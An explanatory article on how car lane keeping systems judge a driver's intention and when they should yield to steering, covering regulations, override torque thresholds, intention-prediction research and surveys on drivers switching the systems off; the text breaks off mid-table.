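# When a lane keeping system should yield to the driver's steering, accelerator or brake

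## Lane keeping and the driver who steers across the line

A lane keeping system is a driver assistance function that tracks a car's position between the lane lines and steers or brakes when the car is about to cross one. Suppose a driver in the right-hand lane of a motorway wants to overtake a lorry. She checks the mirror, forgets the indicator and turns the wheel slightly to the left. As the front tyre nears the dashed line, the wheel pushes back against her hands. She pushes harder, the resistance fades and the car moves across. The driver and the steering motor worked against each other for about a second because her first small movement of the wheel looked much like the drift of a driver falling asleep. The resistance did no harm, and it might have prevented a collision if a motorcycle had been riding beside her rear door.

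Most cars detect a lane departure with a camera behind the windscreen. Software finds the lane lines in the image and works out how far the tyre is from the nearer line and how fast the gap is closing. A sensor in the steering column measures the torque, or turning effort, that the driver applies. Some cars also have radar in the rear corners to detect vehicles alongside or closing from behind. When no lines are visible, the system often has little information for detecting a departure. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/646* (2021), which sets the European Union's rules for emergency lane keeping, does not require the system to work on roads without lane lines.

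The car can correct its path in two ways. The electric motor that assists the steering can turn the front wheels, which the driver feels as a push at the steering wheel. Or the brakes can slow the wheels on one side, which turns the car towards that side with little or no push at the steering wheel.

Four functions with similar names use this equipment, and they are easiest to tell apart by who is driving. With lane keeping assist, the driver drives and the system steers or brakes briefly to stop a drift. Under the industry standard for it, ISO's *Intelligent transport systems — Lane keeping assistance systems (LKAS)* (2014), the driver is responsible for safe operation at all times. Emergency lane keeping is a stronger form of lane keeping assist. Euro NCAP, the consumer programme that rates new cars in Europe, defines it in a draft test procedure, *Crash Avoidance Lane Departure Collisions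 Protocol* (2024), as a correction that is on by default and acts when the car is about to drift over a boundary such as a solid line or road edge, or into oncoming or overtaking traffic.

Lane centring steers continuously to hold the car near the middle of the lane, while the driver supervises and is still responsible for driving. It falls under UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers driver control assistance systems. Automated lane keeping drives the car within set limits, so the driver need not supervise. The United Nations (2020) gave it separate approval rules, Regulation No 157, in force since January 2021.

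When an automated system reaches its limits, it signals the driver to take over. The driver has some seconds to respond, and control passes once, in one direction. In the motorway scene, however, the driver never stopped driving, no signal announced a change of control, and the balance between her hands and the motor shifted twice within a second or so. With lane keeping assist and emergency lane keeping, the driver and the motor can briefly steer against each other like this at every lane change.

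Such contests are now common. Collision Repair Mag reports that 86% of model year 2023 vehicles in the United States had lane keeping assist and 54% had lane centring. The figures come from *Market Penetration Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2024) by PARTS, a partnership in which carmakers pool data with the US road safety regulator. Both features had barely reached the market in model year 2015, according to MITRE, which runs the partnership, and American carmakers have added them voluntarily.

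Elsewhere, lane keeping is becoming a legal requirement. Infostart's *Autóvásárlás a láthatáron?* (2026) reports that the EU made it compulsory on new cars two years before the latest tightening of its rules, and that since 7 July 2026 a car built earlier but not yet registered must also have the required equipment. A new UN regulation extends the EU's emergency lane keeping rules to more countries. It passed by 37 votes to none and took effect in January 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Emergency Lane Keeping Systems (ELKS)* (2025). Australia has aligned its own rule with the UN regulation and will apply it to new models from March 2028 and to all new vehicles from March 2029, according to IGARR's *Australia* (2026). The British government plans to require emergency lane keeping too, although it was among the less popular of 18 proposed technologies in the government's consultation, according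 to a Turkish news report of July 2026, *Birleşik Krallık 18 Araç Güvenlik Teknolojisini Zorunlu Kılıyor*.

### Override, suppression and deactivation

Drivers tend to say "it let me steer" whenever the system yields, but engineers and regulators need three terms to distinguish the different cases this covers.

Driver override is an action on the steering, accelerator or brake that takes precedence over what the system is doing. The driver in the motorway scene overrode an intervention that had already begun, and the system stayed on and could act again at the next line. ISO requires that drivers be able to override the system at any time, at least by turning the steering wheel. The European Commission caps the force they need to apply to the wheel at 50 newtons, about the weight of a five-kilogram bag.

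Suppression comes earlier. The software classifies the crossing as intended, often because the indicator is on, and no intervention starts. The driver feels nothing and usually has no idea that the system held back. From the driver's seat, suppression is hard to tell from what ISO calls the stand-by state, in which the system is on but does nothing because some condition for acting, such as a visible lane line, is missing. (The EU regulation also uses the word suppression when the system pauses because another function, such as emergency braking, is acting. Here it refers only to the driver's intention.)

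Deactivation means that the system switches off. Under the EU regulation, a driver must take at least two deliberate actions to deactivate the system, such as pressing a button and holding it down, and it comes back on the next time the car starts. A carmaker may also have the system switch itself off in declared situations, such as towing a trailer, provided that it comes back on when the situation ends.

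When the system suppresses a correction by mistake, or a driver who has misread the road overrides it, one correction is lost. But a driver who deactivates the system out of irritation won't be protected by it if they doze off later in the journey.

### How much time there is

The standard measure of urgency is time to line crossing. In its simplest form, which ISO gives, it is the distance from the car to the lane line divided by the car's lateral speed, the speed at which it moves sideways towards that line:

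time to line crossing = distance to the line ÷ lateral speed

A car 1.8 m wide in the centre of a lane 3.5 m wide has 0.85 m on each side. At a lateral speed of 0.5 m/s, it reaches the line in 1.7 seconds. A slow drift at 0.2 m/s takes 4.25 seconds, and a brisk lane change at 0.7 m/s takes 1.2 seconds. These times are for a constant lateral speed, so a driver who keeps turning the wheel reaches the line sooner.

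The software can't use all of the 1.7 seconds to work out what the driver wants, because the correction itself takes time. ISO limits the sideways acceleration that a correction may cause to 3 m/s², and recommends that it build up no faster than 5 m/s³. If the acceleration rises steadily at that rate, the car loses its 0.5 m/s of sideways speed in about 0.45 seconds and travels another 0.15 m in that time. In theory, the software could therefore watch for 1.4 seconds before it had to act. Real systems have less time because cameras and motors respond with some delay, a correction at the limit would feel abrupt, and few people drive exactly in the middle of the lane. A car running 0.4 m closer to the line would leave 0.6 seconds for watching.

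The car's motion in that time is weak evidence of whether the driver means to leave the lane. At 72 km/h, a car moving sideways at 0.5 m/s points less than one and a half degrees away from the direction of the lane. In its tests with an overtaking vehicle, Euro NCAP uses lateral speeds of 0.3 to 0.6 m/s for unintended lane changes and 0.5 to 0.7 m/s for intended ones. These ranges overlap, so a system that relied on lateral speed alone would misclassify some manoeuvres whatever threshold its designers chose.

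### Four cases

To decide whether to yield, the system has to estimate whether the driver means to cross the line and whether a vehicle is in the way.

| | Next lane clear | Next lane occupied |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver is drifting** | Warn and steer back gently. If the system misses the drift, the car leaves its lane and perhaps the road. | Steer back early and firmly. If the system misses the drift, the likely result is a collision. |
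| **Driver means to cross** | Stay out of the way. An unwanted push annoys the driver and can hinder a swerve around an obstacle. | Warn and resist, though how hard is in dispute. Yielding may allow a collision; resisting may block an escape from something worse. |

Lane keeping was built to stop cars from drifting out of their lanes. According to the motoring site WhichCar, the Australian government cited research attributing 42% of the country's fatal crashes to unintended lane departures when it consulted on its new rule. The measured benefit of lane keeping is much smaller than that figure might suggest. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) matched carmakers' equipment records with police crash reports from 16 American states. Cars with lane departure warning and lane keeping assist had 5.3% fewer single-vehicle road departures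 than cars without them, and 9.2% fewer of those that caused moderate or worse injury. Warnings alone made no significant difference. The same study found a 49% reduction in rear-end crashes with automatic emergency braking, which is designed to prevent them.

Part of the gap may come from drivers switching the system off. The analysts knew which cars had lane keeping but not whether it was on at the time of the crash, so the 5.3% reflects both how well the systems work and how often owners leave them on. An unwanted push is therefore a safety matter as well as a nuisance if it leads drivers to turn the system off. When it wrote its rules, the European Commission reasoned that drivers may lawfully cross dashed lines, that current technology has particular difficulty telling whether they mean to, and that needless interventions may prompt them to switch the system off. The regulation requires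 correction at solid lines but only a warning at dashed ones, so the push the driver felt on the motorway was her carmaker's choice.

An unwanted push can also do harm directly. A driver who swerves around a fallen ladder crosses the line on purpose, in a hurry and almost certainly without indicating. If the system resists her steering at that moment, it can endanger her as well as annoy her.

There is much less field evidence about steering into an occupied lane. PARTS left out sideswipes, the crashes that matter here, because the police data did not show which of the two vehicles had left its lane. Only 26% of the model year 2023 vehicles in the American count had blind spot intervention, which steers or brakes against a lane change when another vehicle is alongside or closing from behind. Since 86% had lane keeping assist, at least six in ten could resist a line crossing but had no function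 that responds to a vehicle beyond the line.

No fixed rule handles all four cases. If the system always yields to the driver's steering, a driver who has not checked her blind spot can steer into the car beside her. If it also treats every movement of the wheel as deliberate, it cannot correct drifting either. A system that never yields keeps a driver in her lane even when the next lane is empty and she is entitled to use it, or when a ladder is lying across her own.

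A little arithmetic shows what a better rule has to weigh. Let *p* be the probability that the driver means to cross, *M* the expected cost of leaving a drift uncorrected, and *N* the cost of an unwanted push, including the chance that it leads the driver to switch the system off. With the next lane clear, intervening is the better choice when

(1 − *p*) × *M* > *p* × *N*

If *M* were nine times *N*, the system should resist the driver's steering until it was 90% sure that the driver meant to cross. There are no agreed values for *M* and *N*, and a carmaker that is seriously concerned about drivers switching the system off will want it to yield sooner. When the next lane is occupied, *p* matters much less, because a collision does about as much harm whether or not the driver meant to change lane. The harder questions then are whether the sensors have detected the other vehicle correctly and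 whether the driver knows of something they have missed. When the next lane is clear, the right response depends almost entirely on how well the system can estimate *p* in the second or so it has.

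## How the system judges whether the driver means to leave the lane

Because no sensor measures intention, the software has to estimate it from how the driver uses the indicator, steering wheel and pedals, where the driver looks and how the car moves. Warning systems that react only to the distance from the line give many false alarms when drivers cross it on purpose, according to *Lane Departure Warning Mechanism of Limited False Alarm Rate* (2020).

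### The indicator

The indicator is the clearest cue, since drivers rarely switch it on except to turn or change lane. A system that detects it can suppress a correction before the car moves sideways. But drivers often signal late or not at all.

Jokhio, Olleja and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring turn signal usage patterns in lane changes*, analysed 1,791 lane changes that 103 drivers made on motorways around Gothenburg. They counted a lane change as under way once the car's lateral speed reached 0.15 m/s or its side came within 5 cm of the line. Drivers had signalled by that point in 59.9% of lane changes, signalled later in 32.9%, and never signalled in 7.2%. So in about two lane changes out of five, the car was already moving towards the line with no indicator on, although some of the late signals may still have come before the tyre reached it.

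These drivers probably signalled more than most, because they were in test cars full of cameras and 11 professional test drivers made nearly 40% of the lane changes. In earlier studies that Jokhio and colleagues review, signalling rates varied widely with the setting. Drivers signalled 92% of the time in an Ohio study with an observer in the passenger seat, but 44% of the time in a Virginia study without one. On a Chinese motorway, drivers signalled about 40% of the time, rising to only about 65% on the return journey, when researchers had told them to signal before every lane change.

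Drivers signal even less often when they have to change lanes urgently. NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, published an analysis of 135 lane changes that ended in a crash or a near-crash. Drivers had signalled in 85% of the planned moves to the left but in only 24% of the unplanned ones, which they made to avoid a crash ahead. A system that relies on the indicator is therefore most likely to misjudge a driver who swerves to avoid a crash.

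The indicator can also be on when the driver does not mean to leave the lane. If a driver forgets to cancel it after overtaking, the system may suppress a correction that the driver needs a minute later.

### Steering, pedals and sideways movement

The torque sensor in the steering column registers the driver's effort before the car changes direction, so it responds earlier than any measure of the car's path. Both the size of the torque and how fast it rises matter. A quick, firm push suggests a deliberate action, but it is weak evidence if the driver has just woken with a start and wrenched the wheel. A slow, weak push may also be a lane change, because a small steering angle is enough at motorway speed, but it could equally be the weight of a tired arm or a response to a crosswind. Once the motor has begun a correction, hands resting on the wheel also produce a torque reading because they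 resist the motor's movement.

Steering angle is a slightly later signal, and the system must interpret it together with the shape of the road, because a driver following a bend also turns the wheel.

Drivers sometimes cross a lane line deliberately without intending to move into the next lane. A driver may steer sharply around a pothole and then steer back, or keep two wheels over the centre line for several seconds while passing a cyclist. Software that recognises only "staying" and "changing lane" has no correct category for these manoeuvres.

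Lateral speed is easy to measure, but it reveals the driver's intention late. Jokhio and colleagues found that in undisturbed driving it stayed at or below 0.17 m/s for 90% of the time. To find a speed that marked the start of a lane change, they tried thresholds from 0.10 to 0.30 m/s and checked a sample against video. With thresholds of 0.20 m/s and above, some cars had already crossed the line when they reached the threshold. A threshold low enough to detect lane changes early therefore also detects ordinary wandering. Euro NCAP's July 2026 protocol uses overlapping speeds for unintended lane changes (0.2 to 0.7 m/s) and intended ones (0.4 to 0.8 m/s). These ranges include its harder, "extended" tests, and they overlap less in the standard tests alone.

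The pedals provide some further evidence of the driver's intent. Drivers often accelerate before they pull out to overtake, so acceleration can be an early hint, before any steering begins, but they also accelerate on hills or when a speed limit ends. Braking is even harder to interpret. A driver who brakes hard while steering is almost certainly awake and avoiding something, whereas one who brakes gently behind a lorry may have decided not to overtake.

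### Eyes, hands and road markings

Drivers check their mirrors before they steer into another lane. *Active Sensing Shapes Real-World Decision-Making through Dynamic Evidence Accumulation* (2026), a study of drivers' eye movements on real roads, places the start of a lane-change decision one second before the first glance at the rear-view mirror. It treats the decision as over when the driver begins to steer or stops shifting attention between the vehicles ahead and behind. Mirror checks are hard for a lane keeping system to interpret because drivers also check the mirror and then stay in the lane.

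Gaze data improves predictions modestly. The model in *Towards Safer and Understandable Driver Intention Prediction* (2025) predicts a driver's next manoeuvre, such as slowing down, from video. Its accuracy was 68.1% without gaze data and reached 74.6% when it was given a crop of the image around the point where the driver was looking. The smallest crop did not improve accuracy, which was 67.9%.

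Sensors that detect hands on the wheel reveal even less about what the driver intends. Many drowsy or distracted drivers keep holding the wheel. Euro NCAP's test procedure likewise has the tester imitate an inattentive driver by keeping hands on the wheel without applying deliberate force.

The software starts with an estimate based on the type of line, because a crossing at a dashed line is more likely to be deliberate than one at a solid line or a road edge. The estimate fails where drivers have good reason to ignore the markings. Which?'s *Car safety tech driving motorists round the bend* describes a 75-year-old driver in Greater Manchester whose car corrected her steering whenever she crossed the centre line to get past parked cars. She found the sudden spin of the wheel terrifying.

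Roadworks cause a similar conflict. *Jak funguje nenáviděný Lane Assist?*, a Czech motoring article from Auto.cz, describes earlier cars that steered against the driver to follow the old white lines and ignored the temporary yellow ones. A developer told the journalists that the camera was black-and-white and could not recognise yellow. An engineer at the supplier Valeo says that current cameras recognise temporary lines and give them priority, but the article notes that the newest equipment costs more and does not reach every car at once. Old markings that road crews have not removed properly can still mislead the camera, and sometimes the driver.

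### From fixed thresholds to learned models

The simplest way to use these cues is to compare each one with a fixed threshold. *Prediction of Driver's Intention of Lane Change by Augmenting Sensor Information* (2017) lists steering angle, steering speed and pedal position as typical inputs, and warns that assistance triggered this way can work against the driver's intention. Because carmakers have to document their suppression logic for the approval authority, it helps that a threshold is easy to test and explain, but the same value has to serve every driver on every road.

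A more elaborate rule compares the driver's effort with the system's. In *Haptic Shared Control in Steering Operation Based on Cooperative Status* (2015), driver and system both apply torque to the steering wheel. When the two conflict and the driver is leading, the system reduces its assistance. Once the assistance has dropped to 30% of its normal strength, the system treats this as a lane change and moves its target path 3 m in the direction the car is already travelling. The researchers chose the 30% threshold by trial and error. The driver always meets some resistance first, because the system uses the conflict to detect the intention to change lane.

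A learned model combines many signals at once to find patterns. Engineers train it on recordings of people driving, with each moment labelled by what happened next. Yan, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Intention-Based Lane Changing and Lane Keeping Haptic Guidance Steering System*, used a neural network designed for sequences of data. Its six inputs were the driver's head rotation, the car's speed, acceleration and heading, the steering wheel angle, and the distance to the adjacent lane. Sixty times a second, the network used the last three seconds of these signals to predict whether the car would cross a lane line in the next three. The data came from nine people aged 19 to 26, who made 432 lane changes in a driving simulator, and the model was right 94.8% of the time.

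That accuracy may not hold for other drivers, because the researchers tested the model only on data from three of the same nine people. Crossings in this experiment were also normally deliberate, since slower cars ahead gave the participants a reason to change lane. But a car can cross the line because its driver is falling asleep. A model trained to predict crossings could classify that drift as a lane change and suppress the correction, or even help the car across.

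Error rates from real vehicles are higher. *Overtake Detection in Trucks Using CAN Bus Signals* (Alonso-Fernandez, Butt and Tiwari, 2025) describes a study of five Volvo trucks in ordinary commercial service. The method uses signals already on a truck's internal network, such as speed and pedal position, so it needs no camera. It calculates the averages and spread of these signals over short windows, gives them to three standard types of classifier and combines the scores. The data set held 382 overtakes and 865 other episodes. The combined classifier recognised 86.5% of the overtakes and correctly rejected 93% of the other episodes. If a lane keeping system resisted every overtake that this classifier missed, it would oppose about one in seven. The classifier also had an easier task in one respect than a lane keeping system has, since it judged whether a recorded stretch of driving contained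 an overtake and did not have to predict one a fixed time ahead.

Models that predict ahead mostly deal with other people's vehicles. *A Dynamic Scene Interaction Reasoning Framework for Scene-level Lane-Change Intention* (2026) uses three seconds of traffic movement to predict which vehicles will change lane. Its results are F1 scores, which combine the share of real lane changes it finds with the share of its predictions that are correct. Three seconds before the manoeuvre began, the scores were 93.7% for vehicles staying in lane, 89.3% for changes to the left and 87.1% for changes to the right, and they rose as the manoeuvre came closer. A model that monitors the car's own driver has better information, including the steering torque and perhaps the driver's eyes, but these results give an idea of how much accuracy is lost by predicting three seconds ahead.

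Lead times from different studies are hard to compare because researchers count back from different moments. The 2026 model counts back from the start of the lane change. *Decision Making and Ride Comfort Evaluation Based on Lane-Change Prediction* (2026) reports a prediction about 2.5 seconds before another vehicle crossed the marking. Some work counts back from when the centre of the vehicle's rear reaches the line, but *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) objects that the lane change is nearly half complete by then. The difference is decisive for a lane keeping system. If a car 1.8 m wide moves sideways at 0.5 m/s, its centre reaches the line 1.8 seconds after its side does. A prediction made one second before the centre reaches the line would come when the tyre was already over it and the correction should have been finished.

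### What a system can do with the estimate

Most lane keeping systems use the estimate only to decide whether to yield to the driver. Yan and colleagues built a system that also helps the driver change lanes. It normally applies torque to keep the car in its lane. When the network predicts a crossing, the system plans a smooth curve into the next lane and applies torque to guide the driver along it.

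Because the network will sometimes be wrong, the software also checks whether the driver agrees. It compares the driver's torque with its own over the previous second. If they point in opposite directions and the difference in effort passes a threshold, the system treats the intentions as inconsistent and fades out its torque. The strength of its assistance, *K*, then follows

*K* = ½ × *K*₀ × [1 − tanh(4(*t* − 1))]

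where *K*₀ is the strength when the disagreement was detected, *t* is the time since then in seconds and tanh is a standard S-shaped function. The assistance has halved after one second and is down to about 2% after 1.5 seconds. When it is close to zero, the software plans a new path in the lane where the car now is, and the assistance returns.

Twelve people tried the system in a simulator, on a straight two-lane expressway at about 70 km/h. Each drove once without assistance and six times with it, at two strengths and with planned lane changes of four, six or eight seconds. The car wandered less within its lane with assistance at either strength. The researchers preferred strong assistance with a six-second lane change, which shortened the manoeuvre without making the steering abrupt. Disagreements were most common with the four-second version, especially just after a lane change, probably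 because it turned the wheel faster than drivers wanted.

In one run the network predicted a lane change that the driver did not intend, and the system began to guide the car towards the next lane. The driver resisted, the system's torque faded and the car stayed in its lane. Yan and colleagues report that the system followed the driver correctly every time it detected a disagreement. That is encouraging, but the torque takes a second or more to fade, which is slow when a car can reach the line in 1.7 seconds. The driver must also be alert enough to resist. None of the network's six inputs describes traffic in the next lane, so the estimate alone would lead the system to give the same help to a driver who had overlooked a motorcycle as to one with an empty lane beside her.

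### Why most interventions can be unwanted

Even an accurate detector can be wrong most of the times it acts, because deliberate crossings are so much more common than drifts. Suppose that drivers make 200 deliberate crossings without indicating for every real drift. Suppose also that a detector catches 95% of drifts and wrongly flags 5% of deliberate crossings. These numbers are invented, but they show how the arithmetic works:

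| Invented example | System intervenes | System holds back | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real drifts | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Deliberate crossings | 10 | 190 | 200 |
| All crossings | 10.95 | 190.05 | 201 |

The driver feels about 11 interventions, 91% of which oppose something she means to do. For at least half of the interventions to be justified, the detector could flag at most about one in 210 deliberate crossings.

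Using this detector is worthwhile only if *M*, the harm from an uncorrected drift, is more than about 10.5 times *N*, the harm from an unwanted push. For each drift, the detector prevents 0.95*M* of harm and causes 10*N*. At the nine-to-one ratio used earlier as an illustration, the system would do better to stay passive. At a road edge with a ditch beyond it, *M* may be hundreds of times *N*, and deliberate crossings are rarer there, so the same detector could be well worth having.

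### How often drivers switch it off

Surveys suggest that many drivers switch off or avoid lane keeping. In January 2025 the consumer organisation Which? surveyed 1,561 British car owners, and 42% said they switched it off, half of them because they found it dangerous, annoying or distracting. Haghani, Vij and colleagues (2025) report in *Driver assist technology saves lives* that nearly 45% of drivers have turned it off, and mention winding roads, roadworks and faded markings as places where corrections feel unnecessary. In a summer 2026 survey of 1,350 British motorists, commissioned by a car dealership group, a much lower share, nearly 18%, avoided lane keeping assist, according to Carscoops.

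Observations of parked cars give even more favourable results. For *Drivers' use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention*, Cox, Reagan and Cicchino (2024) sent observers to ten dealerships around Washington, DC, in 2023 to check the settings of cars that customers had brought in for service. Lane departure systems were on in 87% of 2,384 vehicles, compared with 51% in an earlier study using data from 2016. The researchers work for IIHS, a safety institute funded by American insurers, and IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* concludes that carmakers have largely solved the problem of annoying alerts.

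That conclusion is too optimistic for some makes, since the rate ranged from 56% to 99% across manufacturers. The American and British figures also measure different things. A driver who switches lane keeping off on country lanes and leaves it on elsewhere counts towards Which?'s 42%, but an observer at a dealership would probably find the system on. Cox and colleagues looked only at systems that keep their last setting when the engine is switched off, and they included some that only warn the driver. In Europe, a driver who dislikes the system has to switch it off again on every journey. Systems that drivers control through a menu were on more often than those with a button, perhaps because a menu is more trouble to use.

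None of these figures separates wrong guesses about intention from other faults, such as misread lines or jerky steering, but they are relevant to how early a system should act. In CarExpert's *Australian drivers are turning off annoying safety systems, study shows*, Yousif Al-Ani of Thatcham Research, which assesses vehicles for insurers, says that a car set to intervene sooner is more insurable but more annoying to drive. However, Cox and colleagues cite earlier work in which the systems that drivers left on most often intervened earlier and prevented more drifts. This may be because an early correction can be gentler, in which case drivers may object more to the force of a correction than to its timing. Differences between makes could also explain the result.

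### Watching the driver as well as the car

Carmakers now have an incentive to use driver monitoring to reduce unwanted corrections. To earn Euro NCAP's highest ratings, a car must continuously track the driver's eyes and head and adjust the sensitivity of its assistance systems accordingly. Euro NCAP calls this connection the Driver State Link, and its lane departure protocol gives the link three of the five points for driver acceptance.

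The protocol describes two levels of sensitivity. At the nominal level, the system must prevent lane departures as Euro NCAP's 2023 requirements demand. At the reduced level, it either suppresses the correction or makes it much easier to override. The reduced level applies only when the driver is unimpaired, has her eyes on the road and makes an input that suggests a deliberate crossing. It never applies at a road edge or when there is oncoming or overtaking traffic.

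The system must return to nominal as soon as the monitoring detects inattention or impairment. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement* (2026) divides these into transient and non-transient states, and classes drowsiness and sleep as non-transient. If the camera can no longer determine the driver's state, the system must return in less than a second. It must also return soon enough to prevent a departure during any continuous glance of up to four seconds away from the road. If the camera can follow the head but not the eyes, the reduced level may continue based on other signs of intention, provided that the car notifies the driver within ten seconds that monitoring is degraded.

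In the invented example, suppose the camera finds the driver attentive in 90% of deliberate crossings and 20% of real drifts, and that these shares also hold among the crossings that the detector flags. If the system holds back whenever the driver is attentive, unwanted interventions fall from 10 to 1, while corrected drifts fall from 0.95 to 0.76. This is worthwhile unless an uncorrected drift is more than about 47 times as harmful as an unwanted push. A drift off the road or into another vehicle could easily do that much harm, which is a good reason for Euro NCAP's exceptions.

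Early impressions are favourable but anecdotal. In *Overbearing safety tech is annoying, but BMW and Polestar have nailed it* (2026), the British motoring editor Paul Barker writes that he used to switch lane keeping off in every car he drove, but no longer felt the need to in the BMW iX3 and the Polestar 3. He also considered ripping out the driver-monitoring camera in a BYD because of its constant warnings, so the monitoring can annoy drivers too.

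A more serious objection is that the camera can establish that the driver's eyes are on the road, but not what she has noticed. A driver who stares straight ahead and turns the wheel firmly meets the conditions for reduced sensitivity, even if she has not checked her mirror. In a lane change, steady attention to the road ahead can even be a sign that she has not looked beside her.

Euro NCAP's exception for overtaking traffic covers part of this case. In its tests of intentional lane changes into the path of an overtaking vehicle, the indicator comes on 0.5 to 1.5 seconds before the steering starts, and the car passes the test only if it still avoids contact. But the exception works only if the car's sensors detect the other vehicle. If they miss a motorcycle beside the rear door, a driver who is looking ahead will meet less resistance from the system than a distracted driver would.

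## How steering effort is shared and when the driver prevails

When a driver resists a lane keeping correction, the driver and the motor apply torque to the same shaft. The shaft turns in the direction of the larger torque, but the software also measures the driver's effort and may reduce the motor's torque in response.

### Three torques on one column

The driver's hands turn the steering wheel, the assist motor turns the column, and the front tyres resist both, because a rolling tyre tends to straighten itself. *Haptic Shared Control in Steering Operation Based on Cooperative Status* adds these torques together in one equation:

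inertia × angular acceleration + damping × angular speed = driver torque + assist torque + tyre torque

Torque to the left counts as positive and torque to the right as negative. Suppose the driver applies 5 N·m to the left while the correction applies 3 N·m and the tyres 1 N·m to the right. The 1 N·m left over turns the wheel further left. If the correction grows to 4 N·m, nothing is left over, and a wheel at rest stays where it is although driver and motor are both pushing hard. (In a car with electric power steering, the same motor also amplifies the driver's ordinary effort. "Tyre torque" here means what the driver still has to overcome after that help.)

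Regulators limit the force at the steering wheel's rim, but engineers work in torque, which is force times radius. With a radius of 0.19 m, the EU's limit of 50 N corresponds to 9.5 N·m. To hold that wheel still against an assist torque of 5 N·m, the driver needs about 26 N, roughly the weight of 2.7 kg. A smaller wheel with a radius of 0.17 m requires 29 N.

These forces are well above what drivers normally use. In *Model-based Evaluation of Driver Control Workloads in Haptic-based Driver Assistance Systems*, Mbanisi, Kimpara and colleagues (2022) simulated a driver overtaking another vehicle without assistance, and the peak steering torque was 2.47 N·m, or 13 N at the rim. Overcoming a 5 N·m correction as well would take about 7.5 N·m, or 39 N, which is three times the unassisted peak but still within the 50 N limit.

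The car measures the driver's share of the steering effort with a torsion bar, a thin steel rod in the steering column that twists slightly under load. A sensor converts the twist into a torque reading, but it can't distinguish torque produced by the driver's muscles from torque caused by the mass of the arms, so limp arms on a moving wheel produce a reading much like that of slight resistance. The cooperative-status researchers concluded that it is difficult to tell whether a driver is being guided by the system or resisting it. Doing so would require measuring the torque that the arm muscles produce, which a steering sensor does not do.

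### How hard the motor pushes

A simple assist law makes the correction proportional to how far off course the car is:

assist torque = *K* × (*e* + *L* × *φ*), up to a fixed cap

Here *e* is the car's distance from the lane centre in metres, *φ* is the angle between the car and the lane in radians, and *K* is the strength of the assistance in newton metres per metre. *L* is a preview distance, equal to the car's speed times a preview time. The motor applies the torque towards the lane centre.

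For small angles, *L* × *φ* is how far the car will move sideways during the preview time. The expression in brackets is therefore the car's offset at the end of that time if its heading stays the same. With a strength of 4 N·m per metre and a preview time of one second, a car that is 0.4 m left of centre and moving left at 0.5 m/s has a predicted offset of 0.9 m, so the motor applies 3.6 N·m, which the driver feels as 19 N. If the car is at the same offset but running parallel to the lane, the motor applies only 1.6 N·m. If it is returning at 0.4 m/s, the predicted offset is zero and the motor applies nothing. With a cap of 5 N·m, the correction stops growing at a predicted offset of 1.25 m.

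The cooperative-status study used this law for continuous lane centring, with a short lag to smooth the torque. A lane keeping assist system could apply the same law only near the line.

The cap on the motor's torque matters most when the driver steers against the system. Mbanisi and colleagues set theirs at 5 N·m so that the driver could overcome the motor. A low cap lets the driver overpower the motor even if the software never detects that she means to leave the lane. But the motor would keep pushing against her throughout the manoeuvre, so many systems also use an override test to determine when it should stop.

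### The override test

The test must distinguish the driver's deliberate steering from anything else that twists the torsion bar. The following example uses invented figures, but the sequence of events is typical.

The software first filters the torque signal, because a pothole can jerk the wheel as hard as a driver can. A simple filter with a time constant of 0.1 seconds follows a steady push closely but lags behind a sudden one. A pothole that produces 6 N·m for 0.05 seconds raises the filtered signal to only 2.4 N·m, while a steady 4 N·m push from the driver raises it past 3 N·m after 0.14 seconds.

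The software then compares the filtered torque with a threshold, say 3 N·m, and checks that the driver is pushing against the correction. To rule out a brief twitch, it also requires the torque to stay above the threshold for a set time, say 0.2 seconds. In this example, the driver overrides the system 0.34 seconds after she starts to push. At a lateral speed of 0.5 m/s, the car moves 0.17 m sideways in that time.

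Next, the motor torque has to fall. If the software cut 5 N·m at once, the driver would still be pushing with the force she had needed to resist it, and the wheel could swing further than she intended. A fade over half a second gives her time to relax her arms, but the car moves another 0.25 m before the resistance is gone. Yan and colleagues tested a slower fade, which only halves the assistance in the first second.

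Finally, the software needs a rule for when to resume helping. It may do so once the driver's torque has stayed low for a while and the car is back between the lines. It should resume at a lower torque than the one at which it yields. With a single threshold, the driver would feel the assistance come and go whenever their effort hovered around it.

### Why a single threshold is hard to choose

If the threshold is too low, the system yields to torque that the driver did not mean to apply. With a threshold of 1 N·m, a force of about 5 N at the rim, the weight of half a kilogram, would override the system. A passive load can easily produce this much torque. IIHS's *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation* (2024) describes a test of systems that monitor the driver through the steering wheel, in which testers attach an ankle weight holding up to five one-pound pieces to the wheel. If it hung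 from the side of a wheel with a radius of 0.19 m, one pound would produce about 0.8 N·m and five pounds about 4.2 N·m. The slumped arm of a sleeping driver could also apply enough torque to end the correction when the driver needs it.

If the threshold is too high, an alert driver has to steer against the motor's resistance. With a threshold of 8 N·m, she would need to apply 42 N to the wheel, which may be hard to do quickly with one hand while swerving around an obstacle. She could also push hard enough to turn the wheel but not hard enough to pass the threshold, and the motor would then continue to oppose her.

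There may be no threshold that separates the two cases. When drivers in the cooperative-status study changed lanes without assistance, their peak torque averaged 1.4 N·m in one scenario and 1.8 N·m in the other. A threshold of 3 N·m would therefore be above the torque of an ordinary deliberate lane change but below that of a five-pound weight. People do push harder when the wheel resists, so the driver can still reach the threshold, but she has to steer against the system unnecessarily to do so.

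A low override threshold can work when the assistance is weak. In *Pairdriver Steering Collaborative Control for Automated Driving*, Shoji, Nakade and colleagues (2023), who work for the steering supplier JTEKT, explain that lane centring usually switches off at a relatively low opposing torque, which makes the change of control feel smooth. A more automated car controls the steering angle more firmly, and its controller works to cancel the driver's input as a disturbance. A brief nudge meets much more resistance, so the change of control needs more careful design.

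### What different cars do when the driver steers

After an override, a system can gradually reduce its torque but stay on, pause and resume by itself, or deactivate. The difference is clearest in lane centring systems because they steer all the time. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) describes tests of four systems in which the driver moved the car gently from one side of its lane to the other without leaving it.

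| System, as tested by IIHS | While the driver steers within the lane | How lane centring comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Ford BlueCruise | Stays on | No action needed |
| Nissan ProPILOT Assist | Stays on | No action needed |
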